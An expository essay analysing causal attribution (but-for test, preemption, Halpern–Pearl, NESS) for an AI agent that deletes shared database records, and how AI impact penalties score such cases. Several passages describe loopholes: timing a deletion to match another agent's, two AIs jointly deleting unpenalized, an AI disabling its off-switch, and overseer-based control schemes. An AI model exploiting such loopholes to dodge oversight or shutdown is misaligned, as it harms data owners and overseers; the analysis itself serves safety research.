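# Overdetermined, preempted and jointly caused outcomes involving an AI and other agents

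## The but-for test and the cases it gets wrong

Many outcomes involve more than one agent. For example, two factories poison the same river, or two officials each reject a request that needed both signatures. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over what each party contributed in such cases. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as running commands or editing files, often alongside people and other AI agents.

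The usual way to find out what one agent contributed to an outcome is the but-for test, which counts an act as making a difference if the outcome would not have occurred without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law, where it is also called "sine qua non". The test is appealing because most people care whether a bad result would have happened anyway. Designers of impact penalties (terms in an AI's objective that lower its score the further it changes the world) use a similar comparison.

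The but-for test works well when one agent acts alone, but when two agents are involved it can attribute none of the damage to an agent that plainly caused it, or all of the damage to each of them.

### One database, four versions of the same loss

Suppose an AI agent A shares a database with another agent B, who may be a person or a second AI. By the end of the day the database has lost 100 records, and nobody has a backup. This could have happened in four ways.

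- A alone: A runs a delete command, and B does nothing.
- Joint necessity: the system runs the deletion only if A and B both confirm it, and both do. In general, joint necessity means that the outcome requires every one of several contributions, so that removing any one prevents it.
- Overdetermination: A and B each send a command to delete the same 100 records, and both commands take effect at the same instant. Overdetermination means that several contributions all take effect and each would have been enough alone.
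- Preemption: A deletes the records at 10:00. B had scheduled a deletion of the same records for 10:05, and when that job runs it finds nothing. Preemption means that one agent brings the outcome about and thereby forestalls another who would have done so.

(A real database would normally process one of two rival commands a moment before the other. The overdetermination version assumes a true tie.)

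A small structural model describes each version exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes such a model as a set of variables and the equations that determine their values. Some variables receive their values from outside the model, and the others depend on variables inside it. Here a is 1 if A sends its command or confirmation and 0 if it does not, b is defined the same way for B, and L is the number of records lost. The function min(a, b) equals 1 only when both are 1, and max(a, b) equals 1 when at least one is.

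- A alone: a = 1, b = 0, L = 100 × a.
- Joint necessity: a = 1, b = 1, L = 100 × min(a, b).
- Overdetermination: a = 1, b = 1, L = 100 × max(a, b).
- Preemption: a = 1, b = 1, p = a, q = min(b, 1 − p), L = 100 × max(p, q).

The preemption model needs two extra variables because the commands run at different times. The variable p is 1 if A's command destroys the records at 10:00, and q is 1 if B's command destroys them at 10:05. The equation for q means that B's command destroys the records only if B has scheduled it and A's command has not already destroyed them. The model copies a standard one from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's rock flies through the space where the bottle was.

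To see the effect of removing an agent, we replace the equation for its variable with the value 0, leave every other equation unchanged, and recalculate L. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, use this kind of intervention to define the but-for test, under which a factor is responsible for an outcome if setting the factor to some other value would change the outcome.

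In the preemption version, removing A sets a to 0, so p becomes 0. Then q is min(1, 1 − 0) = 1, so B's job at 10:05 destroys the records and L is still 100. Removing B gives q = 0 but leaves p = 1, so L is again 100. L falls to 0 only when a and b are both 0. The same procedure gives the rest of the table.

| Version | Loss averted by removing A | Loss averted by removing B | Loss averted by removing both | Commands that destroyed records |
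|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 100 | 0 | 100 | A's |
| Joint necessity | 100 | 100 | 100 | one command, confirmed by both |
| Overdetermination | 0 | 0 | 100 | A's and B's |
| Preemption | 0 | 0 | 100 | A's |

### Where the test fails

The zeros for A are the obvious problem. In the preemption version, A's command destroyed all 100 records, yet the test gives A the same score as a bystander. In the overdetermination version, it gives that score to both agents, though each ran a working delete command. Without the two agents, no records would have been lost, so the loss can't be attributed to bad luck or outside forces.

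Urbaniak and colleagues give an example in which the same pattern would hide discrimination. A bank checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. The bank would also have rejected her if she had been a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit. So by the but-for test, neither her sex nor her credit made a difference, although the bank never looked at her credit.

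The but-for test also fails to distinguish overdetermination from preemption. The rows for the two cases are identical, even though B's command destroyed records in the overdetermination case, where both commands ran at the same time, and changed nothing in the preemption case, where B's job ran five minutes late and searched an empty table.

Substituting the equations for p and q into the preemption model gives L = 100 × max(a, min(b, 1 − a)). For all four combinations of a and b, this equals 100 × max(a, b), which is the overdetermination model. Any method that uses only the list of who acted and the total loss will therefore treat the two versions alike, however many combinations of agents it removes. The values of p and q distinguish the two versions because they record which command actually reached the data. Definitions of actual cause such as Halpern–Pearl's use such intermediate facts.

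The but-for test makes a milder error in cases of joint necessity. It correctly finds that both A and B made a difference, since either could have stopped the deletion by declining to confirm. But each one's difference is the full loss of 100 records, so the two add up to 200 and can't be treated as shares of the loss.

Two agents' actions often overlap only in part, and the but-for test then misses only the harm they share. Suppose A's command deletes all 100 records and B's simultaneous command deletes 40 of the same ones. Removing A would save 60 records and removing B would save none, so the 40 that both commands deleted count toward neither agent's score.

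### Lewis, the courts and the five-minute objection

The philosopher David Lewis gave these cases much of their present vocabulary. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) thought of a cause as "something that makes a difference" from what would have happened without it. He held that an event is a cause of an effect if the effect would not have occurred without it. Preemption shows why he denied the converse. One of two candidate events causes the effect, but the effect would still have occurred if either one alone had been absent. He set symmetrical overdetermination aside in a footnote because he had no firm opinions about it.

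Lewis (1986), in *Postscripts to "Causation"*, later called two events redundant causes of a third when all three occur, the third would still have occurred with only one of the other two, and it would not have occurred with neither. This is the pattern 0, 0, 100 from the table. Lewis divided it into preemption, where one event causes the outcome and the other is only a backup, and overdetermination, where the two have an equal claim to be causes. Philosophers still disagree about overdetermination. Schaffer argues in *Overdetermining Causes* that when two rocks shatter a window at once, each throw is individually a cause, not just the pair.

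Courts have had to decide who is liable in such cases. In the textbook examples, two fires threaten a house. If the fires merge and burn it down together, and each was big enough to do so alone, the but-for test implies that neither fire was a cause. Judges have found this absurd, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on law, they hold both fire-setters liable when both were culpable. If one fire burns the house down before the other arrives, they hold only the person who set the first fire liable for the house. When two acts were each necessary, both parties are commonly liable in full. Applied to the database example, these rules make both A and B liable under joint necessity and overdetermination, and only A liable under preemption. The courts follow the but-for test in the joint-necessity case and depart from it in the other two.

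A natural defense of the test is that without A, the records would have vanished at 10:05 instead of 10:00. A therefore did make a difference, because it deprived the owner of 100 records for five minutes. The commentary to the Model Penal Code, a model statute for American criminal law, takes this approach in general form. Under it, the question is whether the harm would have occurred exactly as it did, not merely whether a harm of that type would have occurred.

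The timing reply has some force, since five minutes is a real loss to someone who needed the records at 10:02. Lewis called an event fragile to the extent that it could not have occurred at another time or in another manner, and he thought there was often no right answer about how fragile an event is. But he showed that very strict standards of fragility create worse problems than they solve. In one of his examples, a man eats a large dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The full stomach slows the poison and slightly alters the death. If any change in timing makes it a different death, the dinner was one of its causes. By the same standard, a routine indexing job that delayed A's command by half a second would be a cause of the lost records. The timing reply also doesn't help in the tied version, because the records vanish at the same instant whether one command runs or two.

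In the running example, the outcome is the number of records missing at the end of the day. The example also has to specify what replaces A's act. "Without A's deletion" could mean that A did nothing, that A archived the records, or that A tried again an hour later, and each alternative could give a different answer. The baseline is the course of events with which one compares an agent's actual effects. In the table, the baseline for each agent is that it sends no command, while everything else follows the equations.

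### Four different questions

Even with the outcome and the baseline settled, it is easy to treat the but-for test as an answer to four questions at once.

The table shows how much difference an agent made, and that amount always depends on the baseline.

Whether the agent was a cause is a question about how this particular loss came about, and it usually has a yes-or-no answer. Preemption shows that an agent can be a cause without making a difference. The reverse also seems possible. In one American case, a railroad negligently delayed a train, and a flood struck it much later and further along the line. The train would have escaped the flood without the delay, yet most people hesitate to say that the delay caused the damage.

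The equations don't settle whether A harmed anyone. If the 100 records were duplicates that the owner wanted gone, A may have caused the deletion and made a difference of 100 without harming anybody. If they were valuable, the question is harder in the preemption version, because the owner would have lost them by 10:05 whatever A did.

Whether the agent is to blame depends on facts the model leaves out, such as what the agent knew, what it intended and whether it had permission. B's scheduled job destroyed nothing, but if B meant to wipe out the owner's data and was only five minutes too late, B may deserve much the same blame as A. If B was a person running an authorized cleanup, B may deserve none.

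Some definitions of responsibility closely follow the but-for test and give the same results. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) count an agent as responsible for a bad outcome only if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome no matter what the others did. In one of their examples, waste from two factories kills the fish in a river only if both pollute. Each factory could have saved the fish, so both are responsible, and each can blame the other. They also consider American states where a prisoner escapes execution only if a clemency board and the governor both support clemency. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to have been innocent, neither is responsible on this definition, because neither could have saved him alone. The factory case matches the joint-necessity version, and the clemency case matches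 the overdetermination version.

Jiang and Naumov note that some would hold the board and the governor each responsible anyway, since each did something that guaranteed the execution. They also suggest that, for now, the owners and manufacturers of artificial agents should probably bear legal and moral responsibility for what those agents do. If so, asking whether A is to blame for the lost records means asking whether the people who built it, or who gave it the power to delete the records, are to blame.

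## How impact penalties score these cases

An AI told to free disk space may delete records its owner needs, because its objective covers only disk space. Designers can't list every kind of damage in advance, and an impact penalty avoids this problem by applying to any large change. Measuring a change requires a baseline, and the usual baselines answer some form of the but-for question. The penalties therefore work poorly when a second agent is involved, and how poorly depends on when they compare the real world with the baseline.

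### The world in which the AI never came on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the AI's objective as

U = u − μR.

Here u is the AI's ordinary goal, such as filtering spam, R measures its impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. u has an upper bound so that no success at the task could outweigh an enormous impact. The baseline is the world in which the AI never turned on. To give that world a real probability, the thought experiment has the start signal cross an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. X means the signal gets through, and ¬X means it doesn't.

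A comparison atom by atom would be useless, because even a harmless AI moves some particles when it runs. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world by a long list of variables, millions or billions of them, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same values count as the same world. In one of their versions, R is the largest gap between the two probabilities of any list of values V:

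R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|.

Suppose the list has a single entry, the number of records left at the end of the day, and everything happens for certain. If A alone deletes the records, an empty database has probability 1 with A and 0 without it, so R = 1. Joint necessity gives R = 1 for both A and B. Overdetermination and preemption both give R = 0, because the database ends the day empty with or without A. Adding a second entry, the number of records left at 10:02, raises R to 1 for preemption but leaves it at 0 for overdetermination. If B's job has only a 90 percent chance of running, the end-of-day entry by itself gives R = 0.1 for preemption.

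Armstrong and Levinstein also noticed a backup that the database example leaves out. If the start signal fails, the engineers will probably try again, and the same AI will soon be doing the same things. The baseline therefore already includes much of the AI's impact. They suggested leaving these later attempts out of the AI's calculation, which amounts to excluding one particular backup by hand.

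### Lost options as a measure of impact

Two later penalties suit reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards how to act in each state of its environment. Both assume the agent has a no-op, the option of doing nothing for one step.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β × d(s; s′) from the agent's reward at every step. Here s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures the distance between them, and β sets the weight. Their own measure, relative reachability, adds up the options that have closed:

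d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(reach(s′; x) − reach(s; x), 0).

S is the set of all states, and reach(s; x) measures, from 0 to 1, how easily the agent could get from state s to state x. In the simplest variant, it is 1 if the agent can be sure of getting there eventually and 0 if it has no chance. An older measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, so it gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

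The state of the database is the number of records left, from 0 to 100, so there are 101 states. From a full database, A can reach all of them by deleting records. After n records are lost, n of the states are permanently unreachable, so d = n/101. The penalty is proportional to the number of records lost, so the scores below are in records.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. For each one the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the most reward of that kind it could collect in the long run after taking action a in state s. With ∅ for the no-op, the penalty is

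Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent's reward is then R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s), where Scale(s) is typically the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅) and λ is a weight. The penalty discourages actions such as breaking a factory's equipment because they make many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designers should have specified. It covers gains as well as losses, because an agent that hides from its own shutdown gains abilities compared with one that lets the shutdown happen.

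In small grid worlds, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to produce cautious behavior. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a much larger game in which the agent should leave certain green patterns alone. On four tasks, the method reduced side effects by 25 to 72 percent compared with an ordinary agent. The paper's side-effect score compares the green cells at the end of the game with those that would have been there without the agent's interference, so a pattern that the game's random cell spawners would have destroyed anyway adds nothing to the score.

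### Which inaction?

Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines. The simplest is the starting state, which would penalize A for the 100 deleted records even if only B deleted them, because the database has changed since the morning. A could avoid the penalty by cancelling B's job. In one experiment, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry customer. Agents using a starting-state baseline with relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, although this had nothing to do with their task. Agents without any penalty usually left the sushi alone.

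The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. With this baseline, the agent is no longer penalized for other people's meals, but another experiment showed a new problem. In that experiment, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt where it would otherwise break. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent is penalized at every step that the vase stays intact. With discounted relative reachability, agents learned to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. An AI assigned to save records from a faulty cleanup script could likewise save them, collect its reward and then delete them.

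The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of the latest one. The penalty for each action applies once, when the agent takes it, so the agent has no reason to put the vase back. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline, combining it with differences in Q-values and penalizing only harmful changes.

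However, comparing only the next states misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later, the broken vase is by then part of the baseline. An inaction rollout fixes this by forecasting what follows from each state if the agent does nothing more. Turner and colleagues compared the two forecasts at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every later step, weighting the difference k steps ahead by (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is a discount slightly below 1.

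*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes AUP one of five ranked objectives for an assistant that should accept correction and shutdown. The no-op in that design leaves the world exactly as it is, so the baseline is the current state. The setting contains only the assistant and a human who can switch it off. If B's command were added, A would be penalized for the lost records whether it joined in the deletion or stood by, so the penalty would give it no reason to stand by.

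### The four versions, scored

Suppose each step lasts one minute, γ is 0.99, and A can't stop B's job or restore anything. In the preemption version, the records would have survived in the five states from 10:00 to 10:04 if A hadn't deleted them. From 10:05 on, they are missing either way. The table gives A's penalty in records. With the inaction baseline, the penalty applies again every minute, so that column gives the total up to 18:00.

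| Version | Inaction baseline, total to 18:00 | Stepwise baseline, next state only | Stepwise baseline, every later moment | Either baseline, end of the day only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 48,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Joint necessity | 48,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Overdetermination | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preemption | 500 | 100 | 4.9 | 0 |

B's penalty equals A's under joint necessity and is 0 in every other row.

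Overdetermination scores 0 throughout, because A's command never changes how many records exist. For preemption, A's penalty for the same deletion is either the full 100 or 0, depending on when the comparison takes place. The 4.9 is 100 × (1 − 0.99⁵), and discounting the future more steeply, with γ at 0.9, would give 41. The total under the inaction baseline also falls between zero and the full penalty, since 500 is about 1 percent of the 48,000 that A incurs when it acts alone.

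So the five minutes from 10:00 to 10:05 can count fully, slightly or not at all. A comparison at the next state gives the same score as for a deletion with no backup, which matches the intuition that A destroyed the records. But this comparison ignores later states, so it gives the wrong result under joint necessity if the confirmations arrive one after the other. Suppose A confirms at 9:59 and B at 10:00. A's confirmation changes nothing in the next state, so A's penalty is 0 and B's is 100. Comparing every later moment raises A's penalty to about 100, provided that A's forecast includes B's confirmation.

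AUP can give a different answer, because Q-values depend on what the agent could do. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every minute the records exist, with the same discount. If A deletes the records alone, it gives up 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or 100. Under preemption it gives up only the first five terms, or 4.9. But if A could have cancelled B's job at 10:04, it could still have collected the reward forever after a no-op at 10:00, so deleting the records gives up the full 100. So a backup that A could have stopped doesn't lower the AUP penalty. Such a backup does lower the penalty if the designers use a rollout of nine no-ops, the length in Turner's experiments, because the forecast then has A doing nothing while B's job runs.

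Dividing by Scale(s) also affects the scores. With only this one auxiliary reward, the scaled penalty is 1 for both A alone and preemption, because in both cases A gives up all the reward left to collect. With a second auxiliary reward, worth 100 and unrelated to the records, the scores become 0.5 and about 0.05, respectively. As *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, AUP protects the agent's own future options. The owner's five minutes with the records count only if one of A's auxiliary rewards depends on them.

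Sometimes the backup cause is the agent's own later action. Turner and colleagues describe an AI that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps, with an auxiliary reward of 1 for each step it stays on. Disabling the switch at step 1 is worth 1/(1 − γ). Doing nothing at step 1 is worth γ/(1 − γ), because the AI can still disable the switch at step 2. The difference is 1. If the comparison were with an actual shutdown, the difference would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the value of γ they used. The version of AUP without rollouts failed their shutdown test for this reason.

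*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the AUP penalty to language-model agents, for which optimal Q-values are rarely available. Several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple heuristics, each score the agent's proposed action and a cautious default such as doing nothing. The penalty is the absolute difference between the two scores, summed over the overseers. Its weight λ rises after a bad outcome and falls after a good one, which keeps bad outcomes near a target rate. On a modified set of software-repair tasks, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that was working against them.

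In the database example under preemption, an overseer that predicts the number of records at the end of the day would give the same prediction for A's deletion and the default, while one that predicts a minute ahead would give predictions that differ by 100. Choosing the overseers therefore has the same effect as choosing when to compare outcomes. Adjusting λ is also difficult, because something has to decide after each action whether that action led to a loss, which is what is disputed when B's job was due five minutes later.

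### What the scores reward

Suppose A earns 10 for freeing the space at 10:00 and loses 0.5 for each record counted in its penalty. Acting alone, A would score 10 − 50 = −40 for deleting the 100 records, so it leaves them in place. If B has a job scheduled to delete the same records at 10:05, a penalty that compares every later moment counts only 4.9 records. A would then score 10 − 0.5 × 4.9, or about 7.6, so it deletes them.

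A's deletion may cost the owner more than five minutes' use of the records, because somebody might have noticed B's job in those five minutes and cancelled it. If the chance of that was 30 percent, A's deletion costs the owner 30 records on average. A penalty on the expected end-of-day loss would then be 15, which is more than the reward, so A would not delete the records. If A estimates the chance at 5 percent, the penalty is 2.5 and A deletes them. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the AI calculates R from its own probability estimates, and they worry about an AI that alters those estimates, but here an honest mistake about B is enough to make A delete the records.

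Krakovna and colleagues give an example without a second agent. An agent is driving a car on a winding road, and the car will crash if the agent does nothing. Spilling coffee on the seats is no loss compared with a crash, so the agent is not penalized for it. The baseline, here the crash, need not be a good outcome. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), work on side effects uses the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard of performance. This is harmless when little happens in the baseline, but a baseline that includes a crash or a scheduled deletion lowers the penalty for everything the agent might do before that event.

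When A and B both have impact penalties, they can both delete the records without being penalized. Suppose B has the same reward and penalty as A, and both decide at once. If A expects B to delete the records, A's own deletion makes no difference, so A scores 10 with no penalty. The same goes for B. If each expects the other to refrain, deleting would score −40, so both refrain. Both outcomes are stable. Two copies of the same AI, each confident that the other will reason as it does, could easily settle on deleting.

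Armstrong and Levinstein noted that several low-impact AIs might have a large impact together, and suggested making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. In the database example, A could calculate its penalty as if B were switched off. A would then receive the full penalty of 100 in the overdetermination and preemption cases. The method fails under joint necessity, because each AI's confirmation does nothing without the other's, so neither AI is penalized for confirming. Armstrong and Levinstein use this result deliberately in an example where two low-impact AIs together aim a laser at an asteroid.

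Under the ordinary baseline, impact penalties make AIs too cautious in cases of joint necessity. Suppose the 100 records are nearly worthless and deleting them would free up storage worth 80, but the designers still set the penalty for losing them at 50. A single AI would score 80 − 50 = 30 and delete them. If A and B split the task and its reward, each gets a reward of 40 and a penalty of 50, so both refuse. The penalties total 100 for a loss the designers valued at 50. If each AI received the full reward of 80 along with the full penalty, they would still do the job, so the problem comes from dividing the reward without dividing the penalty.

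### Must the damage match exactly?

Turner has replied to the worry that an AI will cause damage on the grounds that the damage would happen anyway. In his scheme, the AI makes two forecasts for each step of its plan, one in which it carries out the plan through that step and then stops, and one in which it stops just before that step. Other agents may behave differently in the two forecasts. The AI is penalized for an effect if the effect appears only in the forecast that includes the step and also occurs at the same moment under the full plan. In his example, a large asteroid is on course for the Earth. An AI that causes a strike of its own avoids the penalty only if the impact comes at the same time step, in the same way and on the same objects as the one already coming.

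The reply works for preemption. The forecast without A's command does not include losing the records at 10:00, so A gets the full penalty of 100, and B's job five minutes later makes no difference. Overdetermination still scores 0, because when A and B delete the records at the same time, the outcome exactly matches the forecast. A could avoid the penalty by delaying its deletion to 10:05, which would turn preemption into overdetermination.

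Turner assumes that the AI can identify every relevant agent and perfectly predict both the other agents and the consequences of its own actions. Under those assumptions, a deletion that exactly duplicates B's seems harmless, because B's would certainly have happened. But perfect prediction doesn't help with the two AIs that each delete the records because the other will. Each correctly predicts the other's deletion and duplicates its effect, and the records are still lost.

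Without perfect prediction, duplicating B's deletion can also do real damage. Suppose A wants the records gone and schedules its own deletion for 10:05 as insurance. It thinks that B's job is 99 percent certain to run, but the true figure is 70 percent. A expects to add 1 record to the average loss, and it adds 30. (Turner's scheme also lets an AI off for what other agents choose to do in response, which opens the way to acting through them.)

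The reply also depends on the length of the time steps the AI uses to describe what happens. With one-minute steps, the deletions at 10:00 and 10:05 are different effects. With one-hour steps, they fall into the same step, so A's deletion matches B's and adds no penalty. Very short steps cause the opposite problem, which Lewis raised with his example of the dinner that slowed the poison. If A runs an indexing job that delays B's deletion by half a second, the deletion no longer matches the forecast without that job, and A is penalized for all 100 records that B destroyed.

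Which objects are affected matters as much as when. Turner also describes a version in which the AI counts effects of the same kind without tracking which objects they fell on. A could then cancel B's deletion of 100 old log entries, delete 100 customer records in the same minute, and receive no penalty. Relative reachability has the same flaw if the state of the database is just the number of records left. Listing exactly which records remain would fix this, but it distorts the size of the penalty. There are then 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and losing one record makes half of them unreachable. Losing ten brings the penalty to 99.9 percent of its maximum, so losing the other ninety adds almost nothing.

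The description could also include how the records were lost, with an entry such as "deleted by A's command." Nothing B does could produce that entry, so A would incur a penalty in both the overdetermination and preemption versions. A would also incur the full penalty for taking over an authorized cleanup that B was about to run. Filling in the entry also requires knowing which command destroyed the records, and the forecasts of what would have happened without A don't contain that information.

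## Finding the actual cause when a backup was waiting

An actual cause is an event that brought about a particular outcome, whether or not the outcome would have occurred without it. To test whether a command was an actual cause of the records' destruction, we suppose it was never issued and hold some other facts as they actually were. In the preemption version, B's job deleted nothing. If we hold that fact fixed and remove A's command, the records survive, so under that condition the loss depends on A's command.

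The difficulty is deciding which facts we may hold fixed. If we could hold anything fixed, including things that never happened, we could make B a cause by supposing that A's command had failed. Lewis tried to identify causes without holding any facts fixed.

### Lewis's chain of dependence

Lewis's account, as Baltimore (2011) sets it out, applies the but-for test link by link. One event causes another if a chain of events leads from the first to the second and every link passes the test, even if the first and last events don't pass it directly.

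Tracing a chain of dependence is enough to find the cause in some cases where a backup was waiting. Suppose A's program first removes B's job from the schedule and then deletes the records. The loss doesn't depend on A's program starting, because otherwise B's job would have deleted the records. But the loss does depend on A's deletion, because by then B's job is no longer scheduled. The deletion in turn depends on A's program starting, so a chain of two links connects the program's start to the loss, and A is a cause.

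The argument assumes that if the deletion had failed, A's program would still have cancelled B's job. Lewis defended this assumption by arguing that if the intermediate event had not occurred, it would have been because the first event somehow failed to produce it, and the first event would still have interfered with the backup.

In the preemption version, however, nothing cancels B's job. Philosophers call this late preemption, because the backup stays live until the outcome occurs. In the standard example, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if Suzy's had vanished an inch away. Similarly, if A's deletion had failed at 10:00, B's job would have destroyed the records at 10:05. The loss therefore doesn't depend on A's deletion, and the chain of dependence is missing its last link. Dividing the deletion into smaller steps doesn't help, because B's job would have finished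 destroying the records whichever step had failed.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts about preemption led Lewis to revise his theory fairly radically in 2000. In the new version, as Goh (2020) describes it, one event influences another if changes to the first would have produced a range of changes in the second, and causation is a chain of influence. A's command influences the loss, because if A had sent it at 10:02, the records would have disappeared then. Moving B's job from 10:05 to 10:06 would have changed nothing. But moving it to 9:59 would have changed the time of the loss, so the account rules out B's job as a cause only if that move counts as too large a change. The account also counts the indexing job that delays A's command by half a second as a cause, which is the problem Lewis himself had raised about fragile events.

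### Halpern's three conditions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 that lets us hold facts fixed, and revised it in 2005. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) simplified it. Under the definition, a candidate X in a structural model, which is one or more variables with their actual values, is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold.

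1. X and the outcome both actually happened.
2. There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold them at their actual values and give X some different value, the outcome doesn't happen.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The facts we hold fixed in the second condition are called the witness, though strictly Halpern's witness also includes the different value we give to X. When we hold no facts fixed, the second condition is just the but-for test, so any single event that passes the but-for test is an actual cause. The third condition removes irrelevant additions. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

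The words "at their actual values" were new in 2015. Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions also let variables take values they never had, and needed a further condition to limit the errors this caused. In one example, a prisoner dies if one man loads a second man's gun and the second man shoots, or if a third man shoots. The first man loads the gun, the second doesn't fire, and the third shoots and kills the prisoner. Under the 2001 version, loading the gun is a cause of the death, because we may suppose that the second man fired and the third did not. The 2005 version fixed this case with a stricter condition. The 2015 version avoids the problem because it doesn't let us suppose that the second man fired.

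### The definition applied to the four versions

In the preemption version, the actual values are a = 1, b = 1, p = 1 (A's command destroyed the records), q = 0 (B's job destroyed none) and L = 100. If we hold q at 0 and set a to 0, then p = 0 and L = 100 × max(0, 0) = 0. The records survive, so A's command is an actual cause, and its witness is the fact that B's job deleted nothing.

To test B, we set b to 0. L remains 100 because q was already 0 and p is still 1. Holding a, p or q at their actual values doesn't change this, so no witness makes B's job a cause. Removing both agents would also save the records, but the pair fails the third condition because A's command is enough by itself.

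The same method resolves the case of Alice, whose loan application the bank rejected because she was a woman, without looking at her bad credit. Urbaniak and colleagues hold fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check. A man who had not failed one would have received the loan, so her sex is a cause of the rejection. No witness makes her bad credit a cause.

In the overdetermination version, the model contains only a, b and L. Setting a to 0 leaves L at 100, whether or not b is held at its actual value of 1. Swapping a and b gives the same result. Only setting both to 0 saves the records, so the pair of commands is the cause. Halpern calls each member of such a pair part of a cause, and suggests that what people ordinarily call a cause is often a part in this sense.

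| Version | A's act | B's act | Both acts together | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | cause | not a cause | not a cause | empty |
| Joint necessity | cause | cause | not a cause | empty |
| Overdetermination | part of a cause | part of a cause | cause | empty |
| Preemption | cause | not a cause | not a cause | B's job deleted nothing |

No two rows are the same, whereas the but-for test gave identical results for overdetermination and preemption. Separating the cases this way conflicts with ordinary judgment, since people would normally say that each of two commands that took effect together caused the loss. Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions also count each command as a cause, because they let us suppose that B never sent its command. Writers still mix the two verdicts. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues,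 2026) describes two arsonists who each drop a match big enough to burn the forest and calls each one an actual cause, though under the 2015 definition each is only part of one.

### Merged fires and the NESS test

Lawyers can handle two sufficient causes with the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, meaning a set of actual conditions that together were enough for the outcome. In the overdetermination version, one such set contains A's command, a working database and a full table. Without A's command, the rest of the set would not be enough to lose the records, so A is a cause. B's command doesn't change this because it isn't in the set. B is a cause for the same reason, through a set that contains its command instead of A's.

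The Minnesota Supreme Court faced a case of this kind in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), where a fire from one of the railway's engines had joined other fires before reaching the plaintiff's property. The court upheld the verdict against the railway and approved a jury instruction to consider whether the railway's fire was a material or substantial element in the damage. Jurors didn't have to find that the property would otherwise have survived.

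The NESS test needs some care with preemption because it can seem to make B a cause. B's scheduled job and a full table at 9:00 look like enough to guarantee that the records are gone by evening, and the full table alone is not enough. A defender of the test can answer that a sufficient set must include everything B's job needed to work, including a full table at 10:05, and that condition never held. This answer uses the same fact that q records, so the NESS test and Halpern's definition both require knowing what happened between the command and the loss. Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) gave conditions under which a definition modeled on the NESS test matches the Halpern–Pearl definition of the time, and all the examples Halpern and Pearl had discussed met those conditions.

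The 2015 definition and the law can still give different results when causes differ in size. Halpern imagines that one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, only the two together are a cause. If it takes 80, only the larger company is a cause, because the smaller company's 60 kilograms made no difference whatever we hold fixed. Halpern notes that the law would typically count the smaller company as a contributor too. The NESS test allows this if a sufficient set may contain part of a discharge, since the smaller company's 60 kilograms plus 20 of the larger company's 100 are just enough to kill the fish.

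Halpern prefers to leave the question to a separate measure of blame that reflects what each company knew about the other's dumping.

### Whoever picks the variables

Halpern's verdicts depend on which variables the modeler chooses. Suppose the model includes a database log with three possible entries, "deleted by A only", "deleted by B only" and "deleted by both". In the overdetermination version, the entry is "deleted by both". If we hold fixed that the other two entries did not occur and remove A's command, no entry remains, so no deletion took place and the records survive. A's command now counts as a full cause, and so does B's.

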